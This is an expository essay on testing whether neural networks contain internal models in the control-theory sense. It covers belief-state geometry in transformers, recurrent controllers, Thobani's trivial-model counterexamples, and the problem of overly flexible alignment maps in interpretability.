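At λ = 0.98 the room is almost perfectly comfortable, even though the integrator would lose half its value in a day and a half if its input stopped. Training on short episodes puts even less pressure on the network to integrate exactly, because a slow leak then has little effect on performance.

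Control engineers find the same graded relation in systems they design. *Event disturbance rejection* (2025) simulates a controller whose internal model synchronises with the disturbance and brings the plant's output to zero. When the model's parameters differ slightly from the disturbance's, a small synchronisation error remains and the output does not reach zero. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) notes that regulation generally becomes approximate when frequencies are missing from the internal model. A yes-or-no verdict on a trained network would therefore be of little use. An analyst should report how far ahead the candidate stays accurate and compare this with the accuracy that the observed regulation requires.

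The subspace itself can also be approximate. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the candidate, and G is the controller's update matrix with the error input cut off, the leak is

(I − UUᵀ)GU,

the part of the change that leads out of the candidate. In the two-unit controller, it is zero for the direction (1,1). For unit z1 alone, it is as large as the part that stays inside. A small leak does little harm if the activity it produces fades, as r does, but the same leak into a slow direction that feeds back into the candidate can build up. The size of the leak in a single step therefore doesn't replace a long run.

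### Nonlinear update rules

A matrix fitted to z may fail because z follows a nonlinear rule. Koopman methods keep the matrix but apply it to functions of the state. The analyst chooses a list of functions g(z), such as the coordinates and their products, and fits a matrix K so that

g(next z) ≈ K g(z).

Suppose a network contains the oscillator with coordinates p and q and a unit y whose next value is p². No matrix acting on p, q and y can predict y. But p² is half of (p² + q²) plus half of (p² − q²). The sum p² + q² stays constant, while p² − q² and 2pq form a pair that rotates by 60 degrees a step. With these three functions on the list, the whole system follows a linear rule.

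The new functions also add the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 ± 0.866i. An analyst looking for a copy of a disturbance with a period of six steps would seem to find one in the complex pair, although the network's only oscillator has a period of 12. Longer lists of functions produce more such matches. It is safer to choose the list before looking at the exosystem's spectrum and to check the fitted rule on new trajectories over many steps.

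### Controllers that keep receiving corrections

Suppose the heat loss in the room randomly rises or falls by 0.1 degrees every hour. After 100 hours it has typically moved by about 1 degree. An integrator running without input would still hold the old value, and the real one keeps up only because small errors keep correcting it. This is why *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* questions whether controllers are autonomous in practice. Treating small errors as zero doesn't make the integrator autonomous, because if two rooms both have z = 2 but errors of 0.1 and −0.3, the next values of z are 2.1 and 1.7.

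One repair is to include the correction in the fitted rule:

next z ≈ Fz + Be.

In the room, F and B are both 1 even if the error is never zero. The spectrum test then applies to F, and the closure test checks whether the rest of the state improves the prediction once z and e are known.

The result depends on which signal counts as the input. The Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, shows why. For a heat loss that moves at random, with measurements y, it follows a rule such as

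next z = z + 0.3(y − z) = 0.7z + 0.3y.

If an analyst treats the measurement y as the input, the fitted eigenvalue is 0.7, which suggests that the filter's state decays. If the input is instead the surprise, y − z, the eigenvalue is 1, which matches the weather. Both fits are correct. A continuation test has the same ambiguity, because z fades when y is held at zero but stays constant when the filter is fed its own predictions. The second version is the fairer test for a network that receives raw observations. An error-feedback controller avoids the problem because its expected error is zero, so the error is already the surprise.

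Baltieri and colleagues also define a model for systems with inputs. It consists of a map μ from the states x of the modelled system to the states of the model, and a map ν from the inputs i of the modelled system to the model's inputs, where ν may also depend on x. The two must satisfy

μ(next state of x under i) = next state of μ(x) under ν(x, i).

In every state x, the available inputs i must also be able to produce every input of the model. A system without inputs can therefore have only models without inputs. Under this definition, a constantly corrected controller can have a model only if the analyst treats the random gusts as an input to the room, not as part of its state.

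### Reading the controller's state as a belief

Another repair is to interpret the controller's state as a belief about the environment. A Bayesian filtering interpretation assigns each controller state a probability distribution over hidden states. It is consistent if, whenever an observation changes the controller's state, the new state's distribution is the one Bayes' rule gives. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model in the sense of the internal model principle gives rise to a consistent interpretation of this kind, but with sets of possible hidden states instead of probabilities. This is a rather poor kind of filtering, because observations never affect the belief and the beliefs assigned to different controller states never overlap.

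*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem in which observations matter. The controller may keep receiving input and need not observe the whole environment, but everything is still deterministic. The theorem starts from a set of good joint states of controller and environment. The controller is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good states that the system never leaves. The belief of controller state x is the set of environment states that occur with x in R.

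Consider a room that loses 1, 2 or 3 degrees an hour and a heater with the same three settings. Each hour a sensor reports "too little", "right" or "too much" heat, and the controller moves the setting one step if necessary. The good states are those in which the setting is at most one step off. If R contains all of them, setting 2 corresponds to the belief that the loss is 1, 2 or 3, and setting 3 to the belief that it is 2 or 3. When the report at setting 2 is "too little", the loss must be 3. The controller moves to setting 3, whose belief includes 3, so the interpretation is consistent. (Virgo and colleagues allow a belief to be wider than the evidence requires, which amounts to forgetting.)

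The analyst could instead let R contain only exact matches. Every setting then corresponds to certainty about the loss, the sensor always reports "right", and the observations play no role, as in the internal model principle. Both interpretations are valid for the same heater, and Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer chooses between them. Their theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief. The interpretation is informative about a network only if the network's beliefs change with its state and inputs.

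An experimenter can measure consistency by decoding a belief from the activations, updating it on the next observation using Bayes' rule, and comparing the result with the belief decoded after the network has processed that observation.

### Belief states in transformers

The most detailed results of this kind come from networks that predict text rather than from controllers. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit tokens. Their Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which reuses the network, each state persists with probability 0.9 and produces its own token 85 per cent of the time.

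An observer who starts with no information gives each state a probability of one third. After the observer sees one A, the probabilities are 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent. A second A raises the first state's probability to 97 per cent, while a B instead lowers it to 36 per cent and raises the second state's to 59 per cent. All the beliefs that can arise form a fractal when plotted in a triangle.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the observer's belief and recovered the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. It collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

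They also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. This process leads to 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The layers combined contained all 36 in linear form, though no single layer did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This is a demanding test of injectivity, because the network keeps states apart even when distinguishing them doesn't help predict the next token. A failed linear test would be less informative, because a hand-built transformer solves this task without representing the beliefs linearly.

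An accurate belief automatically passes the closure test with inputs, because under Bayes' rule the new belief depends only on the old belief and the new token. Passing therefore does not show that the network computes each belief from the previous one, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in a one-layer transformer instead adds up what each earlier token, taken alone, implies about the present hidden state. Without new tokens, a belief about Mess3's hidden state moves towards one third for each state, and its distance from that point is multiplied by ζ = 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to one particular other state. The attention weight on a token n places back was approximately proportional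 to ζⁿ. With x = 0.15, ζ is 0.55, so the weights fall by about 45 per cent for each step back.

Adding separate contributions only approximates Bayes' rule. If each state produces its own token 60 per cent of the time, two As in a row give the first state a probability of 0.747 by addition and 0.735 by Bayes' rule. After four As, the values are 0.87 and 0.81. The MLP that follows adjusts the sums so that they nearly match the correct beliefs.

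When x exceeds one third, the eigenvalue ζ is negative, and a token's influence changes sign with every step back. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a transformer with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry. A transformer with two heads learned the full geometry because the heads attended to alternate positions and wrote in opposite directions. The trained mechanism matches the environment's spectrum, with the eigenvalue appearing in how the network weights past tokens. As in the permutation experiments, the network does not store a value and update it from one token to the next.

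*Pretty Linear Liars* points out that Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the directions they recovered. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) did intervene, on language models prompted with sequences from hidden Markov models. Patching the belief steered the predictions, whether the experimenters replaced the whole residual vector or only the subspace found by the probe. In OLMo-2-1B, however, even replacing the whole vector had no effect, although a probe decoded the belief well.

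*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares models with predictors that use only the last k tokens. This baseline matters because older tokens may have little influence. After eight places, a token's influence falls below 1 per cent of its original size when ζ = 0.55, but only to 27 per cent when ζ = 0.85, so a model with a short memory is easier to detect at the higher value.

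*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text that moves around a ring of eight hidden states. A linear probe fitted on 4,000 documents recovered the belief about the current state from a model trained on this text. The probe also worked fairly well on a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, since enough text from one state reveals which state it is. R² was about 0.08 higher for the first model, which the researchers attribute to knowledge of how one state constrains the next. Most of the probe's success therefore required no knowledge of the dynamics. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) separately requires that a proposed set of states predict transitions in new data, and that changing the state have the expected effect on predictions.

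### Different histories that lead to the same state

In board games, the correct state is known exactly. Researchers have recovered the positions of the pieces from the residual stream of transformers trained on Othello moves. Shai and colleagues connect this result to their own work, since the board position determines which moves can follow and is therefore the belief state of the game. But the list of moves also determines the position, so a probe could succeed even if the network works out the board from scratch at every move.

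The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from automata theory, gives a stricter test. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when every possible continuation is either valid after both or invalid after both. The network should therefore predict the same legal continuations after any two orders of play that reach the same position, and its predictions for different positions should differ in at least one continuation. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that in 2024 Vafa and colleagues used measures based on this theorem to show that a model can pass the usual tests for a world model and still hold an incoherent state.

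The heated room allows the same test. If its controller receives the errors 0, 2, 0, 0 in one run and 1, 1, 0, 0 in another, the integrator ends at 2 in both. A controller that stores only this total must then respond identically in both runs if the later errors are the same. If a network responds differently, its state includes something besides the total, or it does not compute the total reliably. The test can be run without locating z, but passing it would not show where z is.

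### Recurrent networks trained as controllers

No published experiment appears to train a network to regulate by error feedback and then check it for the internal model that Wonham's theorem requires. The closest is *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025), which trained recurrent networks of 100 units to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. In each 50-step episode, the network received only the position and produced a force.

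Learning went through three stages. At first the networks pushed against the current position, like the proportional controller in the heated room. At this stage, the joint system of network and mass has eigenvalues 1 ± √σ, where σ measures the alignment of the input and output weights and is slightly negative. If σ were −0.04, for example, the modulus would be 1.02 and the oscillations would grow 2.7-fold over an episode. The loss then plateaued until the recurrent weights could support an estimate of the velocity, which the network never received as input. At that point the joint system became stable. In the last stage, the mass reached the target quickly and without oscillating.

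Ger and Barak call the second stage "building a world model". In control theory terms, the estimate is of the plant's state, because this task has no exosystem. The earlier *Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports that recurrent networks in a controller learned to estimate a valid state of the system.

Their second task does have an exosystem. The network had to make a cursor follow a target that moved in two dimensions as a sum of oscillations at four frequencies. It learned the frequencies one at a time, from lowest to highest. Each time the loss dropped, the network began to track a new frequency accurately and the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix W changed. While the network was learning the second frequency, its tracking of the first temporarily got worse.

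We would expect this if the network were adding oscillators to an internal model. W is also the right place to look for the copy, since the joint system of network and cursor must be stable and cannot contain it. But Ger and Barak present the result as a finding about learning, not as a test of the principle. The principle also applies only if the tracking error is the network's only input.

If the error is the only input, then under the linear theory one copy of four frequencies requires eight eigenvalues close to the unit circle. Robustness to any change in the plant requires two copies, and so 16 eigenvalues, because there are two errors. But the units are nonlinear, and their response flattens for large inputs, so an oscillation of constant size will usually need eigenvalues of W with a modulus somewhat above 1.

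*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) shows why the test has to cut the network's input. In recurrent networks trained to act in repeated episodes, the hidden state settled into a closed loop and returned to it after the experimenters disturbed either the network or the environment. But the environment stayed connected throughout, and a network that merely followed a repeating input would also settle into a loop and return to it. An exact linear oscillator in isolation would instead keep whatever amplitude the disturbance gave it.

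The missing experiment is small. It involves training a tracking network on the error alone, holding the error at zero once tracking is accurate, and recording whether the hidden state keeps oscillating at all four frequencies. The next step is to weaken the cursor's response along one axis and repeat the measurement. Ger and Barak's published code already contains the training loop.

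## Ruling out mappings that would find a model in anything

Every test of a candidate's dynamics relies on a map from activations to the candidate's value. A flexible enough map can supply the matching dynamics by itself, so even a network without an internal model can pass. Control theory has the same problem, and its simplest case comes from a forerunner of the internal model principle.

### A regulator that never moves

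Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have cited the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, as proof that a good controller needs a model of what it controls. In Thobani's account, the state of the system, S, and the state of the regulator, R, together determine an outcome, Z. A regulator is good if it minimises the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. If R also has the lowest possible entropy given S, then R is a deterministic function of S, which is all that being a "model" of S means in the theorem.

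Suppose a room loses 1, 2 or 3 degrees an hour, each equally often, and Z is the heat supplied minus the heat lost. A heater that always supplies 2 degrees leaves Z at −1, 0 or 1, with an entropy of about 1.6 bits. One that matches the loss keeps Z at 0, with zero entropy. But a heater that always supplies 5 degrees more than the loss also gives Z zero entropy, because the definition only requires the outcome to be predictable, whether or not it is desirable.

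In this room, a good regulator has to respond differently to each heat loss. Thobani describes a golf green where this isn't necessary. S is the hole's location, R is the putter's angle, and Z is whether the ball goes in. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is therefore a good regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's location, because a constant is a function too. The putter therefore models the hole by the theorem's definition, even though nobody could learn anything about the hole from the putter's angle.

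Thobani also finds a gap in the proof. For a given S, a good regulator may vary among several values of R that all lead to the same Z, so a designer could pick one of them without changing Z. This shows that some good regulator is a function of S, but not that every good regulator is. Conant and Ashby call the regulator with the least entropy given S the simplest, but Thobani replies that a noisy regulator may be easier to build.

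Wonham's principle excludes the putter if the hole can be in more than one place, because different exosystem states must then have different controller states. The principle also requires the controller to follow a rule of its own. Thobani argues that even these criteria admit systems that nobody would call models.

### A spring that copies the road

Thobani's bicycle has a suspension spring and rides over uneven ground. The exosystem is the terrain under the front wheel, described by its height H and by the change ΔH from this moment to the next. The controller is the spring, described by its length and the change in its length. The frame is the plant, and regulation is perfect while the frame stays level. The terrain follows a simple rule:

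next H = H + ΔH,  next ΔH = ΔH/2 if ΔH is at least 0.1 in size, and 0 otherwise.

The ground starts at H = 0 with ΔH = 0.4, rises through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.75, and then stays level. The height determines the force on the spring, and the force determines the spring's length, both one-to-one. The spring's state therefore follows a rule simply because the terrain does, and different terrain gives different spring states, so both of Wonham's criteria hold.

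The spring counts as autonomous because the formal condition concerns only which states follow which, not what causes them. Thobani takes the error signal to be the change in force, which is zero on level ground even though the ground is still pressing on the spring. If someone lifts the wheel, the spring returns to its resting length whatever the terrain is like, so it can't stand in for terrain it isn't touching.

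An obvious fix is to require that the exosystem does not act on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani answers that people who apply the principle to brains would then have to check this condition, which they seldom discuss. He also gives an example that still works when the condition is met.

### A rock that models the waves

This example needs only a clock, which is in a different state at every moment, and a record, which preserves the exosystem's first state and never changes. Thobani takes the idea of the clock from the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed in 1996 whether a rock implements every finite automaton.

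A rock lies by the sea, where a wave arrives every hour, alternately high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Either way, the rock stays there. The rock also emits radiation in a regular pattern, which serves as the clock. Its state consists of the number of hours that have passed and the place where it lies.

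At this point the rock doesn't match the waves, because a high wave occurs at many different clock readings. Thobani's construction produces a match by sorting the rock's states into groups:

1. Take any state of the rock, such as (3, seabed).
2. Work out the first wave from the place. The seabed means it was low.
3. Read the number of hours from the clock.
4. Apply the waves' own rule that many times. Low, high, low, high: the current wave is high.
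5. Group this state with every other state that gives the answer "high", and group the rest under "low".
6. Treat the two groups as the states of the controller.

| Hours passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on the beach | high | low | high | low |
| Rock on the seabed | low | high | low | high |

The groups now correspond one-to-one to the waves and alternate as the waves do, even though only the first wave touched the rock. If every state counts as on target, regulation is also perfect.

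Step 4 brings the exosystem into the definition of the controller's states. The rock has only a clock and a resting place, and the waves' rule appears only in how the analyst sorts the rock's states. If the waves repeated every 12 hours instead, a rock with 12 possible resting places would also work, with its states grouped differently. The same method works for any process that follows a fixed rule, so one rock could "model" countless processes at once, depending on the sorting.

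Thobani argues that using the rock to predict the waves would require an infinitely long list of the states in each group, because the clock never repeats. That may be true of most groupings, but a short rule works for his own example. The wave is high if the number of hours is even and the rock is on the beach, or if the number is odd and the rock is on the seabed. For a more complicated process, an analyst could replace the list with a short program that runs the process from its first state. The predictions would be right, but they would come from the program, and the rock would supply only the time and the starting point.

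### Systems that run side by side

Two accurate clocks in different towns match without any clever grouping. Each runs by itself, and anyone who reads one knows what the other shows, so by Wonham's criteria each contains a copy of the other. But they agree only because people set both correctly, and if someone moves the hands of one, the other keeps running as before.

The definition of a model in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* openly admits a related case. Suppose a system has two parts, m and f, that never affect each other:

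next (m, f) = (M(m), F(f)).

If a system has two uncoupled parts, m and f, the map that keeps m and drops f meets the definition, so m is a model of the whole system. For example, if m is a clock and f is the temperature of an unrelated room, the clock is a model of the clock and room together, even though you can't learn the temperature by reading the clock. The paper calls this model trivial because the parts are not coupled. The paper's own version of the principle also uses a map that keeps only the controller's state, so dropping a coordinate does not by itself make a model trivial.

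The two clocks complicate this diagnosis. They are not coupled either, but an analyst can learn about one from the other if they start at the same time. If each could start at any reading, every combination of readings would occur, and neither would help predict the other. An analyst who always starts a network and its environment in step can't distinguish this kind of agreement from a working model, so some test runs should start them out of step.

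### Unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms

Interchange interventions do not protect against such coincidences if the analyst may choose any map, even though they change the activations and check what happens to the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

An alignment map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for this, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, allows any invertible function. The theorem states that for any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five assumptions, some invertible function makes the two agree perfectly under every swap of values from actual runs. The assumptions are:

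- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

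Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. In their small trained networks, no two of the 1.28 million inputs they tested had the same activations. They concede that some language models may be unable to produce every output.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. The hypothesised algorithm first stores whether p equals q, then outputs 1 if they are equal and p is 1. This algorithm gives the right answers, but the network may compute them differently. We number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4, and choose a map that gives the activations for input n the coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate stands for the variable "p equals q", and the second stands for everything else. Since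 n identifies the whole input, the first coordinate is enough to determine whether p equals q.

Suppose the analyst copies the first coordinate from a source run on 00 into a base run on 10. The coordinates become (1, 3). In the algorithm, the variable now has the value "equal" while p is still 1, so the output should be 1, although both inputs normally give 0. No actual input has the coordinates (1, 3), so the map may translate them back into any unused activation vector. The analyst picks one for which the network outputs 1. After the analyst does this for all 12 mixed pairs, the algorithm gets a perfect score.

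The return half of the map therefore contains the right answers, much as the sorting of the rock's states contained the waves' rule. Both constructions start with a system that preserves complete information about its past, and the analyst adds the structure. Intervening doesn't rule out such a map, because the map also determines what each intervention does to the network.

The theorem covers only algorithms without loops, so it does not apply directly to a controller that keeps updating a state. It still applies to the tests of whether a network uses a variable, which come before any test of dynamics.

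### Maps learned for untrained networks

A perfect map might exist and still be impossible to learn from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained different kinds of map. The simplest used whole neurons, another used rotations, and the most flexible was a neural network that can bend the activation space but has an exact inverse. They began with the four-object equality task from the original work on distributed alignment search.

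On a network that solved this task with over 99 per cent accuracy, rotations again scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored its comparisons. But reversible maps scored close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

Every kind of map scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when tested on the hypothesis that the network merely stores the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible maps were too small to learn the required function. When they trained a map on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, it scored over 99 per cent on those examples. A low score can therefore be due to the limits of the map rather than to the network.

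The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The hypothesised variable was whether the giver in the sentence was named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet models of every size scored 100 per cent under a reversible map when their weights were still random.

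The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible map gave almost perfect scores at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers gave perfect scores only later in training, and a rotation came close only once training was complete. Repeats with five other versions of the model gave mostly similar results, but in one version that had learned the task, even the complex maps failed.

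### Simpler maps

Restricting the map to rotations excludes the lookup table in the proof. The best evidence that this restriction helps comes from networks trained to use a known algorithm. If A, B and C are three comparisons, "(A and B) or (B and C)" always has the same answer as "B and (A or C)", but computing them produces different intermediate results. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first formula and others to use the second. In the layer where training had placed the intermediate results, rotations gave the formula the network was trained to use a perfect score and the other formula about 75 or 65 per cent. More general reversible maps gave both formulas nearly perfect scores.

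But a rotation can miss a genuine internal model. Suppose a controller stores heat losses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 degrees in two on-off units as 00, 01, 11 and 10. This is Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in one digit. The controller can hold the stored value while the error is zero, as an integrator does, but no weighted sum of the two units gives the heat loss. Sutter and colleagues cite research on recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, so the possibility is not just theoretical. A linear map can also be too permissive. Distributed alignment search found usable random structure in very wide untrained networks, and one town clock's reading can be matched to the other's without a complicated translation.

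One could allow more complex maps and demand more evidence for them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much more evidence a given increase in complexity should require, which is the dilemma in their title. Researchers who train probes faced the same question. Some gave a probe arbitrary labels to see how much it could memorise. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe the probe.

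Limiting the map's size in bits would exclude a long list of rock states, but not a short program that runs the waves' rule for the required number of hours. So when the hypothesis is about dynamics, the map should also be too simple to simulate the exosystem. For example, it could be a fixed calculation that takes no more steps after 1,000 hours than after one. This would still allow the even-or-odd rule for the alternating waves, so a very simple exosystem is a poor test case.

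### Untrained networks and new data

On the name task, a comparison with untrained networks would have shown that the perfect scores were worthless as evidence. The difference between trained and untrained networks' scores is harder to interpret. The fully trained Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters scored lower than their random versions, possibly because late training made their activations harder for the map to use.

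Comparing a network before and after training can also wrongly rule out an internal model that relies on the architecture. A transformer's residual stream and cache preserve values even before training, so the network might learn only to write errors into them and read out the total. A test of whether a value persists would then give the same result before and after training. The comparison has to test what training added, by checking that errors update the value and that the heater responds to it.

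Another protection is to fix the map and then test it on new data, which must differ in any details the map could have memorised. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but their names were not, and the maps for random networks still scored 100 per cent. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model failed. For the trained model, the reversible map still scored perfectly and the rotation reasonably well. Presumably the map for the untrained model had learned which activations produce each name.

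When the hypothesis concerns dynamics, the new data should also include longer runs. A map that only lists rock states would fail once the run outlasted the list. But a map that contains a program for the waves' rule would keep succeeding, so testing on new data doesn't remove the need to limit the map. Testing on new data can also reject a real model if the network encodes it differently in different contexts, because a map fitted to one wording of a prompt would fail on another.

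### Contact with the world

The spring, the rock and the town clocks differ in how they depend on the outside world, and two experiments are enough to distinguish them from the integrator. The first disconnects the controller from the exosystem while the system is on target. The second leaves the controller connected and suddenly changes the exosystem's state.

| System | After the cut | After the sudden change |
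|---|---|---|
| Suspension spring | Loses the match | Follows the terrain |
| Rock by the sea | Keeps the match | Loses the match for good |
| Clock in another town | Keeps the match | Loses the match for good |
| Integrator in the heated room | Keeps the match | Matches again after two hours |

Only the integrator does well in both, and either experiment alone would admit at least one of the false cases.

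Both experiments can exclude too much. A controller in a noisy world may lose track of the disturbance soon after the cut, even if it modelled the disturbance well while it received small corrections. Thobani points out that an error-feedback controller is never completely independent of the world, because the error gives the controller new information whenever it goes off course. He suggests that a weaker degree of independence may be enough. The sudden-change experiment can also reject useful models. A harbour gate that opens according to a tide table depends on a good model of the tides, but it would not adjust if the tides shifted by an hour.

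### Whether the system uses the match

Thobani also proposes that someone or something, such as the controller itself, must use the model's variables as predictions about the outside world, and that the match must help explain success at a task. The rock fails this requirement because nothing depends on where it lies. The town clocks fail as models of each other because neither uses the other's time.

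The spring is a less clear case. Thobani regards its match with the terrain as a by-product of the terrain pressing on it, but the spring's length affects the frame, so squeezing the spring would make a difference. By intervention alone, the spring's state could therefore count as used, and the cut is needed to show that the spring has no information of its own. Intervention is also the natural way to test for use in a neural network, but the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that the result is informative only if the map is restricted.

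Whether a network uses a model also depends on the task, as the swap of "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's activations showed. A network can use a model of the weather to answer questions but not to set the heater. It would be a mistake to reject that model altogether, though it would not be an internal model for regulation.

How strict the requirement is depends on what counts as a prediction. The controller in the heated room uses z as a prediction, in a modest sense, of the heat the room is about to lose. Thobani notes that many people who believe in internal models also expect the ability to simulate an action's consequences before taking it. An integrator can't do that, and Wonham's theorem does not imply that any controller can. Requiring simulation would exclude the devices engineers had in mind when they proved the principle.

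Thobani also expects opposition from enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's activity in its environment. Some of them hold that a controller's behaviour over time can itself amount to a model, without any internal representation. He replies that they would need some other way to exclude trivial cases.

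## Applying the criterion to the whole network

An analyst may cluster the neurons, search for subspaces and test the candidates without finding any part of the network that qualifies. The analyst can still claim that the whole network is the controller and contains the internal model. How informative this claim is depends on what "the whole" includes and how the network's memory works.

### Counting everything as the controller

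An analyst who can't find a suitable controller projection γ could use the identity, γ(x) = x, so that the "controller" consists of the weather, the network and the room. Wonham doesn't discuss this choice, but its consequences follow from his definitions.

Error feedback requires that two on-target states with the same controller state also have the same next controller state. Under the identity, two such states are the same state, so the condition always holds. Detectability and injectivity also hold, because any two different states in the attractor A have different controller states from the start.

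On the target set K, the controller's dynamics α_C are then the system's own map α, so the theorem's second conclusion reduces to "α equals α". The only remaining claim is that the states in A change as the exosystem does, which Wonham had already assumed as part of internal stability.

This result does not depend on regulation. With the heater off, the error follows "next e = e/2 + d", and with a loss of 2 degrees the room settles 4 degrees below the target, at the outdoor temperature. The resting states (d, 2d) change as the weather does, and different weather gives different states. By this standard, an unheated room has an internal model of the weather because the weather is part of the system.

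An analyst could make this mistake without noticing. If a language model writes a story about a thermostat and describes the weather, the text contains the exosystem, which here is the weather. Finding that the model's complete state follows the weather's rule would then reveal nothing new.

### Counting the network as the controller

Now suppose the weather and the room lie outside, and γ keeps the complete state of the network. Injectivity is then a nontrivial condition, because a network can fail it. For example, suppose a program gives the network only the last 1,000 errors each hour, without its earlier replies, and the network computes afresh each time. After 1,000 hours on target, the input is a list of zeros whatever the weather. The network must therefore supply the same heat to a room that loses 2 degrees an hour as to one that loses 3, so at least one of them leaves the target.

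A transformer that keeps its full key-value cache doesn't have this problem, but it fits Wonham's set-up badly. Internal stability requires constant weather to correspond to a constant state of the total system, but the cache grows every hour. The cache also keeps a record of the room's starting temperature, so two runs that start at different temperatures never reach the same state, even in the same weather. To apply the theorem, the analyst has to group the caches and treat each group as one controller state.

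With such a grouping, Thobani's rock needed only a clock and a record of the exosystem's initial state to meet the criterion. His examples are physical objects, but a full cache also meets both conditions. The number of stored positions grows at every step, so it serves as a clock until the network reaches its context limit. The entries for the earliest observations never change, so they serve as a record if those observations determine the exosystem's initial state. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely give different texts different activations, so the network doesn't need to be trained.

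For example, the heat loss d could follow a 12-hour cycle, d = 2 + p, where p is the cosine of an angle that grows by 30 degrees an hour. An untrained network outputs gibberish, which the program treats as no heat.

| Hour | Angle | Heat loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 90° | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 120° | 1.5 | 3.25 |

The analyst sees only the errors and the replies, and uses the room's rule, "next e = e/2 + d − u", to calculate that the first two losses are 2.5 and 2. A loss of 2.5 occurs at both 60 and 300 degrees, but it falls to 2 an hour later only if the angle was 60. After 1,000 hours the angle has made 83 full turns and four more steps, reaching 180 degrees, where the temperature loss is 1 degree. Sorting all caches by this calculation produces 12 groups that follow the weather's rule exactly, although the network has never heated the room.

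The experiments that excluded the rock don't reliably exclude the cache, because the cache also stores later errors. The analyst could calculate the loss from the latest errors and replies, and the match would then survive a sudden change in the weather. If someone cuts the connection and sets the error to zero, the calculated loss falls outside the possible range of 1 to 3 degrees. The map could then count forward from the last plausible values.

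The construction fails if the program discards the oldest entries, because the original record is gone. It also fails if the weather changes at random, because early observations then no longer determine later weather, even if the program counts the hours. The main objection, however, is that the heater would behave the same way whatever the record contained. A claim about the whole network needs to connect the stored information to the network's actions. Several theorems do this by starting from what the agent achieves.

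### Beliefs that an observer assigns

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues treats the agent as a single unit. Write r(x) for the agent's action in state x, and ψ(x) for its belief, which again consists of the environment states that occur with x in the chosen set R. Suppose the agent takes action a and its sensor shows s. Write update(B, a, s) for all the environment states that are now possible if the environment was previously somewhere in B. The beliefs are consistent if

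update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(next x)

for every state and every sensor value. They prove that this holds exactly when the system never leaves R.

Such an interpretation can credit even the untrained network with the beliefs of a perfect reasoner. Suppose the observer counts every room temperature as good and lets R contain every combination of cache and weather that can arise when the room starts at the target. At hour 0 all 12 angles are possible, so the network's belief contains all 12. The error of 2.5 at hour 1 leaves two angles, and the error at hour 2 leaves one. The observer can assign these beliefs because the cache stores every observation, though the network has done no reasoning about the weather.

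Setting a real target rules out this interpretation. If only errors of up to 1 degree count as good, the unheated room has no regulating set, so the theorem assigns it no beliefs. But by the theorem, an agent has consistent beliefs under which its goals are always met if and only if it regulates. An analyst who already knows that a network regulates therefore learns nothing more about it from the interpretation.

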